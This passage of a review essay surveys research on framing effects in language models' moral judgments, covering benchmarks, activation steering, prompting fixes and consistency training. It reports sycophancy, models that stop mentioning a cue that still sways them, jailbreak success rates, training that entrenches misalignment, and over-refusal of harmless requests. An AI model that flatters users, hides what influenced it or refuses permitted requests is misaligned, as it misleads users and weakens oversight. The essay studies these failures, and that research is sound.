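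Sauter and Schirmer also report that models that agree with people more often on the original dilemmas don't necessarily shift as people do. They compared these shifts using a rank correlation, which is high when the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the model most. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on 35% of the original dilemmas but had correlations of 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. GPT-4.1 agreed on 50% but had correlations of −0.12 for benefits and 0.15 for suffering.

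These exceptions are real, but the paper's main text overstates the point when it calls the two kinds of agreement "largely detached". If we average each model's three correlations, using the appendix's figures for all 22 models, the averages correlate at about 0.6 with the models' agreement on the original cases. Agreement on the original cases therefore predicts human-like shifts moderately well, at least in this sample.

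The individual correlations are also very imprecise. The 132 people were divided among four versions, so about 33 judged each one, and the human shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average shift. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, and most of the reported correlations are below that.

### New facts or new wording?

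The three additions fall into different categories under the earlier division of edits into relevant, irrelevant and contested. Making the hostages your family changes a fact, though impartialists would deny that it should change the verdict. The screams make the suffering more vivid, but anyone would assume that hostages are terrified. The consequentialist version repeats that innocent deaths would be prevented, which is closer to a framing change because saving the hostages already implies it, but it adds a new benefit in preventing the gang's further crimes. A reader could also take the extra clause as a hint that the writer favors the killing.

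Models therefore responded most to the addition whose status is least clear, and least to the one that most plainly changed the facts. Some of the difference could come from the extra text, because the consequentialist versions are about 10 words longer than the originals and the emotional versions about 12, while the relational versions are only 1 or 2 words longer.

Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length could have tested this, but Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't include such a control. The omission matters because Shaw and colleagues, who counted shifts in either direction, found that even neutral, unrelated passages changed answers to ambiguous dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer found a consistent shift towards breaking the rule, so irrelevant text probably can't explain the whole result. But every addition in their dataset was designed to favor breaking the rule.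 Additions that strengthen the case for keeping it, such as giving the gang leader young children, would show whether models follow the reasons or simply become more permissive when a story has more detail.

Changing the numbers in a case is a cleaner test of stakes. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) held everything else about the characters neutral and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. Llama 3.2 90B acted with a probability of 0.1 when acting would lose ten lives for each one saved, and 0.6 when it would save ten for each one lost. Most models showed a similar rise when they read the case as text, but the rise was often smaller when they saw it as an image, so a model's sensitivity to stakes can depend on the format.

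Models also weigh lives differently across cases. The *CORDA* (2026) benchmark gave models explicit rankings of values to follow. Under the same ranking, all ten models diverted a trolley to save five people, killing one, in more than 90% of runs, yet models let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person for their organs. The transplant choice fails to follow the instructions, but it doesn't necessarily show that models miss the stakes, because many people draw the same moral distinction.

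### Turning the response up and down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control these responses inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The method finds how the activations differ between an original dilemma and its new version, then adds or subtracts that difference while the model answers. If $h(x)$ is the activation at the end of the prompt, the steering vector is

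$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[h(v(x_i)) - h(x_i)]}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the increase in the model's probability of breaking the rule in dilemma $i$, or zero if there was no increase. The dilemmas that moved the model most therefore count most. Adding $\alpha s$ to the activations should amplify the response when $\alpha$ is positive and reduce it when $\alpha$ is negative.

Steering worked roughly as intended on 32 dilemmas not used to build the vectors. Without steering, the fitted shifts were about 9 points for benefits, 2 for suffering and 6 for closeness. At $\alpha = 5$ they were about 20, 15 and 14. At $\alpha = -5$ they were −2, −11 and −3, so the strongest negative setting overshot badly for suffering. A system prompt telling the model to ignore the relevant kind of context reduced the response more than steering did for benefits, but not for suffering or closeness.

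The steering vector seems mainly to make the model stricter or more lenient overall, so the results don't show that steering can remove sensitivity to context while leaving other judgments alone. In the main test, Sauter and Schirmer steered only the new version of each dilemma and compared it with the unsteered original. When they steered the originals instead, the probability of breaking the rule changed just as fast, by 2.0 to 2.8 points per unit of $\alpha$, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 for the new versions. A developer would have to steer both, since a deployed model receives only one version and nothing marks it as the original. Based on the fitted slopes, setting $\alpha$ to −5 for both would leave a gap between the versions of about 11 points for stated benefits, slightly more than the 9 points without steering.

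Sauter and Schirmer report that steering also lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on tests of general knowledge, language and everyday moral judgment. Losses on parts of the moral test, ETHICS, were larger than its average shows. When they reduced the response to suffering as far as possible, accuracy on commonsense morality fell from 70.8% to 58.6%. Two of the five subtests stayed at about 50%, roughly chance, at every setting, so they could not show a loss and kept the average from falling further.

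### How sensitive should a model be?

Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions on how a model should respond to moral dilemmas. The first is that it should refuse to answer, which they consider inadequate because users can get around refusals and because a model that helps with decisions has to handle moral detail. The second is that it should apply rules consistently however someone describes the situation. This suits institutions that must treat identical cases identically, but it risks ignoring real differences, such as the one between a routine act and an emergency. The third is that it should respond to context as people do, which raises the question of which people to imitate.

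The third position conflates two aims: responding to context as a typical person would and responding to it for good reasons. If people break rules for their families more readily than they should, a model that copies them will copy the error. Sauter and Schirmer recognize this and warn against treating their survey as an ideal. A model could instead respond only to facts that bear on the verdict, while acknowledging that people disagree about whether some facts do. Following a fixed rule or matching a survey average would not produce this behavior.

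### What is right and what people do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies who has done wrong, rather than who would benefit from breaking a rule, as Contextual MoralChoice does. Its prompts describe someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes have four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranges from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

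All six models became more likely to answer "yes" as the crime grew worse and less likely as the relationship grew closer. The size of these effects depended on the question. On average, models said more than 90% of the time that reporting was right and that they would do it, but only about half the time that people would do it. Their predictions about people also depended much more on the relationship than their other answers did. When a best friend was burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

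*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes this as an inconsistency that could make models' advice rigid. But it is consistent to think that people often fail to do what is right, and recommending whatever people usually do would be poor advice. The more interesting question is whether the models give loyalty enough weight when judging what is right, and yes-or-no answers can't show this. A model's judgment could favor reporting a brother much less strongly than reporting a stranger, and the answer could still be "yes" to both.

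The predictions are largely untested. Four annotators checked 80 cases, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions, but they judged whether someone *should* report the crime, not whether people would. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether each prompt was run once or three times, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller variation is noise.

### Noticing what matters

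In all these tests, the prompt states the important fact briefly and clearly. Real users often bury it in a long story. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find it. Six models and a group of ordinary people read short cases, listed the morally relevant features, weighed and explained them, reached a judgment and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

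The first experiment used 12 published cases, in which the moral issues are usually obvious. No model did worse than humans on any of the five tasks, and four of the six models did better at identifying relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features in these cases.

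The differences were modest. The analysis gives each system a score $\beta$ relative to the human answers, and a judge prefers the system's answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying features, −0.35, so judges would prefer its answer to a human's about 41% of the time. The figure is 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 47% for DeepSeek V3. Moral philosophers did no better than ordinary people, so either their training didn't help or the judges didn't value what it added.

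The human answers also had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of several human responses to each case, favoring those with the most persuasive justifications, but used each model's first response. Besides the irrelevant details, the two experiments differed in other ways, including their subject matter and the countries most judges came from. Burying the relevant features among irrelevant details plausibly caused the decline, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the later MORPH-1K results suggest that stronger models identify much the same features with and without added noise.

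### Harm to others and harm to oneself

Forgetting to fasten your child's seatbelt seems worse than forgetting to fasten your own, because someone else bears the risk. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used 23 such pairs to test whether language models make this distinction, and whether particular internal components are responsible for it. Fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters completed phrases such as "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is morally" with words like "right" or "wrong".

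Liga and colleagues tested each model with and without the word "morally", giving 28 combinations of model and wording. In 11 of them, the model's answers differed more between good and bad conduct when other people bore the consequences. The other 17 showed no clear difference, but 23 pairs may be too few to detect a small one.

In each model, Liga and colleagues found ten attention heads, parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that strongly influenced its moral answers. These heads were just as important for judging whether something was rude, unwise, badly made or poorly reasoned. Disabling them removed a fifth to a quarter of the model's preference for the better conduct, in moral and non-moral cases alike. A few hundred neurons in some Llama models seemed to matter more for moral cases, but disabling them weakened judgments about harm to others and harm to oneself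 by nearly the same amount. Only two models showed a larger effect for harm to others, and the difference was one or two points.

The models still represent who is harmed. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations picked out the version with harm to others in 90% of the pairs. The ten heads that Liga and colleagues found to drive the verdict make little use of this information, but they account for only some of the preference, so other parts of the models could use it. These results come from small models completing sentences without their usual chat format, so the verdicts of a large chatbot giving advice could depend more on who is harmed.

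## How can framing effects be reduced?

Researchers can reduce framing effects by changing how they read a model's answers, changing the prompt or retraining the model. The first approach works well on moral dilemmas, though it helps researchers more than users. Changing the prompt has mixed results, and some prompts make models much less consistent. The main training methods reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, but their developers tested them on multiple-choice questions with known answers, not on moral dilemmas.

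All three approaches require somebody to decide in advance which differences between prompts are irrelevant.

### Averaging over several forms of a question

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question in several forms and average the answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, the collection from which Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas come, and used this method to score models' choices. An action's score is the probability that a model chooses it when the form of the question is picked at random.

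Suppose a model would support telling your friend's partner about the lost savings 60% of the time if the form of the question had no influence. Suppose also that a bias towards "no" shifts its answers by 20 percentage points, and a bias towards the last option shifts them by 5.

| Question | Order of options | Supports telling him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Do you approve of telling him?" | Yes, no | 35% |
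| "Do you approve of telling him?" | No, yes | 45% |
| "Do you oppose telling him?" | Yes, no | 85% |
| "Do you oppose telling him?" | No, yes | 75% |

Averaging the four forms cancels both pulls and gives 60%. Reversing only the order of the options would not remove the pull towards "no", since the first two rows average 40%. Reversing the question also cancels a pull towards the affirmative verdict, like the one in GPT-5.6-Luna, because an affirmative verdict then stands for the opposite view.

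Real pulls don't add up this neatly, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. In the logistic model that Huang uses, a biased model might support telling him in 38% of answers to one question and 92% of answers to its reverse. The average is 65%, but without the bias, the model would support telling him 73% of the time. Averaging therefore puts the model on the correct side but understates the strength of its view.

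Averaging across question forms can also make a model look undecided when its answers don't reveal a view. If a model answers "no" to everything, it supports telling him 0% of the time under one question and 100% under the other. The average is 50%, the same as for a model that is truly undecided. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* therefore also measures how consistent a model's answers are across question forms.

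Researchers have used the same idea with rating scales. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) presents utilitarian dilemmas with the original and reversed scales and averages the ratings. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does the same for a moral questionnaire because nothing shows which direction of the scale is closer to a model's real view. It averages only for models that engage with the questionnaire in both directions.

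Huang's results suggest that measuring a model's bias once and subtracting it from later answers wouldn't work, though it would take less work. With "yes" and "no" as options, the Gemini models leaned towards whichever came first, while every sizable position effect in the Claude models favored the last. The same model could lean the other way when the options had different labels.

Averaging across forms of a question does not remove anything the forms share. If the story describes your silence as "deceiving" the partner, every version of the question has that slant. Paraphrasing the story won't help if the paraphrases keep the slant. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared reframed stories with paraphrases that kept the original framing. Retellings slanted toward particular values flipped decisions about 21 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did, while more vivid retellings flipped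 them no more often.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once benefits from averaging only if the developer's software also asks the model other versions of the question and averages the answers. This would take several times as much computation, but it would also show when the answers differ, which is a good reason to tell the user that the case is close.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

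Another remedy is to remove the answer options, as in Huang's free-text test, where a judge model recorded the decision in each reply. This step was reliable. Two judge models never recorded opposite decisions in the 22,471 replies where both found a decision. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether a reply contained a decision. Swapping or relabeling the judges' options didn't reverse any decision.

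The recorded decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with both a model's averaged yes-or-no answers and its ratings. This is good evidence that all three methods remove most of the bias caused by the answer format.

The prompt still has to ask for a decision, because unprompted advice like that in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study is hard to classify. Huang sensibly recommends that a deployed system escalate the few cases where the reply chooses neither option, instead of forcing an answer.

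This method assumes only that the answer format is irrelevant. A slant in the story would affect the free-text answers too.

### Prompts that ask the model to think differently

Instructing a model not to be influenced by framing can make it more easily influenced. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on questions that presuppose an answer, using data that included moral judgments. Telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes made it more sycophantic.

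*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of prompts on moral dilemmas. Its benchmark, OMIT, measures omission bias with two versions of each story. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is suffering. A friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, your friend is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to have them do it. In the omission frame, your friend is about to do it, and you decide whether to stop them.

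Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live would answer "no" and then "yes". OMIT counts both patterns as frame-consistent. It counts two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias, because in both cases the deer lives in one version and dies in the other. The three rates add up to 100%.

Lee and colleagues built OMIT from 680 ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, 657 of which GPT-5 turned into valid pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair from five philosophical perspectives: utilitarianism, Kantianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least one perspective consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the other.

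This selection makes the test harder than a typical set of dilemmas. The average omission-bias rate was 30% on the selected dilemmas, about 17% on a random sample of all the valid pairs, and about 12% on a sample of the pairs that were left out.

### Why a low omission-bias rate can mislead

Eight models answered the 218 pairs directly, without reasoning first:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
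| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The larger model in each family had less omission bias. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had omission-bias rates between 6.0% and 25.2% and were frame-consistent in 72.5% to 85.3% of cases.

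Gemini 2.0 Flash often answered "yes" to both frames, so it favored opposite outcomes in 29.0% of cases, compared with 15.6% for Llama-3.1-70B, a difference of more than three standard errors. If we counted only omission bias, Gemini would look like the least biased of the eight models, although the uncertainty ranges for its omission-bias rate and Llama's overlap.

"No" always means doing nothing in OMIT, so Lee and colleagues can't distinguish omission bias from a pull towards the word "no". Adding questions where "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help separate them. The pull towards "no" is clearly weaker in OMIT than in Huang's test, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything in Huang's test but had an omission-bias rate of only 17.9% in OMIT.

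OMIT also assumes that it is irrelevant whether the outcome will happen by default, which is contestable, as the debate about doing and allowing harm shows. Stopping a friend who has already decided to act also involves interfering with them, which could be a reason to answer "no" in the omission frame. An answer that is consistent across frames is therefore not necessarily better, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that either acting or not acting is morally superior.

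### Four prompts and their results

Lee and colleagues tested four prompts on the same eight models:

- **Step by step:** Reason before answering.
- **Argue the opposite:** Give a tentative answer, make the best case against it, then give a final answer.
- **Imagine the reverse:** Give a tentative answer, imagine the same case with the default reversed, then give a final answer to the original.
- **Principle first:** State a general moral position on the situation, without using "yes", "no" or the action in the question, then apply it.

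The table shows how often each model was frame-consistent, followed by the averages for all three rates.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Argue the opposite | Imagine the reverse | Principle first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.0% | 67.0% | 18.8% | 25.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | 54.1% | 40.5% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 66.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 74.8% |
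| Gemma-3-27B | 65.6% | 72.9% | 59.2% | 45.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.2% | 75.8% | 35.3% | 50.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 84.8% | 74.8% | 77.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.4% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 63.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.0% | 77.9% | 69.4% | 30.7% | 74.3% |
| Average, frame-consistent | 63.7% | 71.7% | 54.3% | 42.0% | 68.2% |
| Average, omission bias | 30.0% | 14.0% | 40.4% | 56.7% | 20.7% |
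| Average, action bias | 6.2% | 14.3% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 11.1% |

Step-by-step reasoning cut average omission bias by 16 points, but consistency rose by only half that amount because action bias rose by the other half. The principle-first prompt had the same problem. It cut Llama-3.1-70B's omission bias from 11.0% to 1.4% but raised its action bias from 4.6% to 19.4%, which made the model less consistent overall.

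The principle-first prompt also sharply raised Llama-3.1-8B's omission bias, to 89.6%. Without that model, principle-first would have the highest average consistency, at 76%, compared with 74% for step-by-step reasoning and 66% for direct answers. Developers would need to test the prompt on their specific model before relying on it.

The two prompts that made models less consistent both ask for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that models tend to answer "no" when they are uncertain and then rationalize it, whereas starting from a principle gives them a view about the outcome. This is plausible, but their own check only partly supports it. They examined the step-by-step reasoning in 517 cases where a model's direct answers had shown omission bias. Language about principles or duties appeared in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 45% of those that didn't change,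 but also in 62% of those that switched to action bias. Such language is therefore associated with losing omission bias, whether or not the answers become consistent.

### Rewriting the question with DeFrame

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) presents a prompting method for reducing framing effects in social bias. In one of its test scenarios, only a man and a woman stayed behind after a party. One version of the question asks who was acting irrationally, and the other asks who was acting calmly and reasonably. The correct answer to both is that there isn't enough information.

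DeFrame calls the model four times. The model first answers the question, then rewrites the question with the opposite framing, so that "irrationally" becomes something like "reasonably". It then writes a guideline for answering both versions consistently and fairly, and finally uses the guideline to check and revise its first answer.

Lim and colleagues measure the effect of framing by subtracting the bias score on negatively framed questions from the score on positively framed ones. On BBQ, the benchmark that includes the party question, scores run from −100 to 100, and scores above zero mean answers match stereotypes. Llama-3.2-3B scored −13 on positively framed questions about disability and 28 on negatively framed ones, a gap of 41 points. DeFrame reduced the gap to 3 points. Across eight small and medium models, it reduced the average gap on BBQ by 92% and the average bias by 93%.

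These results are probably weak evidence about moral verdicts. Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ questions whose correct answer is "unknown", and the DeFrame prompt recommends "cannot determine" when there isn't enough evidence. A model that always answered "unknown" would therefore get a perfect score. On moral dilemmas, such a model would be perfectly consistent but give no advice. DeFrame also tells the model never to let traits such as age affect its answer, but age can matter morally, for instance when someone asks whether to leave a child at home alone.

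Another of their benchmarks is closer to moral judgment because it asks for decisions, such as whether to give a patient a kidney. The results were less impressive here. On the comparison between women and men, the average gap between framings fell by more than half, but most of the drop came from one model, and the gap grew in three of the eight models. The benchmark also measures only whether a model treats groups differently, so if a new wording made the model reject men and women equally often, the score would show no framing effect.

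Lim and colleagues didn't test DeFrame on moral dilemmas. The nearest evidence comes from the "imagine the reverse" prompt in OMIT, which also asks the model for an initial answer and then has it consider the opposite version. That prompt reduced consistency in all eight models. DeFrame reverses an evaluative word, while OMIT reverses what happens by default, but the OMIT result is still a reason to expect less from DeFrame on moral cases.

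### Training on the model's own answers

Consistency training changes the model itself. The goal, as *Position* (2026) expresses it, is

$$f(g(x)) = f(x),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $g$ is an irrelevant change to it and $f$ is the model's response. Sycophancy breaks this rule when a model changes its answer because the user has stated a preference.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the method. Both pair a clean prompt with a wrapped prompt, which is the same prompt with a cue added. The clean prompt might ask "What is 2 + 2?" and list the options, while the wrapped prompt might add that the user likes one of the wrong answers.

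Output-level training first records the original model's response $y$ to the clean prompt. It then fine-tunes the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt by minimizing

$$L_{\text{output}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response. If the cue has reduced that probability to 50%, the loss is 0.69. If training raises it to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11.

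Activation-level training tries to make the model process the two prompts in the same way. It compares the model's activations on the two prompts and minimizes the average squared distance between them:

$$L_{\text{activation}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,t}\left\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{original},\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The comparison covers only the closing text that both prompts share, such as the question after an opening cue. The model has already processed the cue by then, so the activations can still reflect it. Unlike activation steering, this method permanently changes the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to intervene each time the model answers.

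An early experiment suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues replaced a small model's activations on the wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt, which raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%.

After training, researchers tested five models on MMLU. They measured how often the models avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and how accurate the models were without any suggestions.

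| Model | Avoids the suggestion: untrained | Output training | Activation training | Accuracy: untrained | Output training | Activation training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
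| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Output training and activation training both worked well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, output training helped a little, while activation training had no clear effect on sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well, which fits the Gemma results better than the Gemini results.

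Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than on its own, reduced its accuracy to 66.4%.

Consistency training assumes that the cue is irrelevant and that the response to the clean prompt is good. Both assumptions are reasonable for arithmetic but harder to justify for moral dilemmas. If the cue is "my friends all think I should tell him", training the model to ignore it settles the contested question of how much weight other people's opinions should have. There may also be no clean version of a dilemma, because the options have to appear in some order and the question has to be worded in some way.

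Output training could make some framing effects worse. If a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of telling him?", training it to give the same answer to "Do you oppose telling him?" would teach it to contradict itself. The developer would have to change the second answer to "yes" to keep the verdict the same.

### Matching rates instead of responses

Copying a whole response also teaches a model not to mention the cue. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worried in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a model could still be influenced by the cue but stop mentioning it, which would make the influence harder to detect. Their method controls only how often a chosen behavior occurs.

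For each version of a question, the model gives many responses, and a classifier marks each with $T = 1$ if it shows the behavior and $T = 0$ if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share that show it with the cue, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share without the cue. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

Suppose the model picks the user's suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A response with that answer gets a reward of $-(0.35)(0.6) = -0.21$, and any other response gets $-(0.35)(-0.4) = +0.14$. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, so the 40% rate falls. When the two rates match, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning or on whether the model mentions the user's suggestion.

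Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with output-level training on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained the models on one kind of cue, a short argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on that cue and five others. Output-level training reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only rate matching produced a clear average improvement for GPT-OSS.

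Rate matching had a stronger advantage in keeping the models open about the cue. When the cue had changed an answer, both models were much less likely to mention it after output training, even if that cue wasn't in the training data. Rate matching caused no significant drop in mentions of untrained cues, though GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less often.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from two fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions. The questions were also very hard, with accuracy below 25%, and Imran and colleagues compared a single response with the cue to a single response without it, so some of the changes they counted were probably random. Rate matching also needed about four times as many training responses.

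In principle, rate matching suits moral dilemmas better than the other training methods because it can use the average across all versions as its target, so it doesn't need a clean version. If a model supports telling the partner in 30% of its answers to one question and 80% to the reverse, training could pull both rates towards 55%. The developer would still have to decide which versions ought to match. Even if both rates reached 55%, two runs of the same question would still give different verdicts about half the time.

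Nobody appears to have tested consistency training on moral dilemmas yet, including Irpan and colleagues and Imran and colleagues. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that earlier experiments covered only sycophancy and attempts to get around safety training. Consistency training doesn't always reduce sycophancy, either. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that it amplified sycophancy in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

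De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried a different kind of training. They had a model argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. The trained model's verdicts were more consistent across presentation orders, but its moral judgment did not improve.

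## What can be lost when a model is trained or prompted to be consistent?

A model could become more consistent by ignoring details that should affect its verdict. The best-known training methods partly guard against this, so a model is unlikely to end up giving the same answer to every case, but there is a real risk that it will ignore some relevant details. The evidence is indirect because it comes from other tasks or other kinds of training.

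### A constant answer has zero loss

Africa and Mani write the general goal of consistency training as minimizing

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\Big[d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\,f(x,\tau_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a case, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it, $f$ is the model's answer, and $d$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If a model gives the same answer $c$ to every prompt, then

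$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[d(c,c)\big] = 0,$$

which is the lowest value the loss can take.

Suppose $d$ is the squared difference between the probabilities of answering "tell him" in the savings case. Three models might answer as follows:

| Model | $200, wording A | $200, wording B | $20,000, wording A | $20,000, wording B | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds to stakes, small framing effect | 15% | 25% | 75% | 85% | 0.01 |
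| Responds to stakes, no framing effect | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Ignores stakes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model with the small framing effect gives much better advice than the one that ignores the stakes, yet it has the higher loss. The ideal model and the one that ignores the stakes have the same loss, because no term compares the $200 case with the $20,000 case.

Training would not necessarily produce a constant answer. If it could adjust each pair separately, it would move 15% and 25% to 20%, and 75% and 85% to 80%. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that makes it less responsive to wording could also make it less responsive to the amount of money.

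### Why total collapse is unlikely

The usual methods don't minimize this loss alone. They train the model to respond to an altered prompt as the original model responded to the clean one. If the original model answered "keep her secret" at $200 and "tell him" at $20,000, those answers are the targets. With equal numbers of each, a model that ignored the amount would do best by answering "tell him" half the time, for an average loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. A model that matched each target 95% of the time would have a loss of about 0.05. Activation-level training similarly discourages ignoring the amount, because the original model's activations also differ between the two cases.

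The protection is weaker if the target comes from the model in its current state, because the target can then drift during training. The appendix to Africa and Mani's paper appears to describe a version like this.

The training data also have to include cases that call for different answers. Irpan and colleagues used consistency training against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. They kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. Every target was therefore a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data perfectly.

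Output-level training on these data cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful, and the model answered only 75.5% of them. Activation-level training hardly affected these refusals, with 88.3% of the requests answered, but it stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to how they selected the final model, and expect that mixing in harmless requests would fix it. That seems likely, and the same remedy should work for moral dilemmas. If every training case favored keeping a secret, a model could learn to favor secrecy instead of ignoring the wording.

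### When a cue is also evidence

The harder problem is deciding which cues the model should learn to ignore. Suppose someone tells a model that they walked out of a dinner because a friend joked about their job, and adds, "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." This sentence could push a sycophantic model to agree. It is also evidence that the person overreacted, especially since those people probably heard the story from the narrator, who could have told it in their own favor.

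How much evidence it provides depends on the details. Suppose the model starts out thinking it equally likely that the narrator did and didn't overreact, and that a typical listener would say "you overreacted" 70% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. One such opinion raises the probability to 70%. Three independent opinions raise it to

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%.$$

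If two of the three people were repeating what the third had said, the probability would still be only 70%. A training pair that adds the sentence but keeps the same target teaches the model to give their opinion no weight.

Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy data could encourage this mistake, because the user's suggestion in the altered prompts was always wrong. They measured resistance to wrong suggestions and accuracy without suggestions, and neither measure would show whether a model had stopped learning from users who were right. They warn more generally that models "might mis-generalize by ignoring too much information".

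A relevant fact can easily end up among the cues a model is trained to ignore, as in an example from Africa and Mani. In the clean prompt, a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. The altered prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to answer as if the user hadn't mentioned it. But a client's attitude to risk is one of the main things a financial adviser needs to know. Their choice is understandable because they were trying to fix models that gave reckless financial advice, and a cautious answer may be right for an emergency fund anyway.

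### Over-invariance in image classifiers

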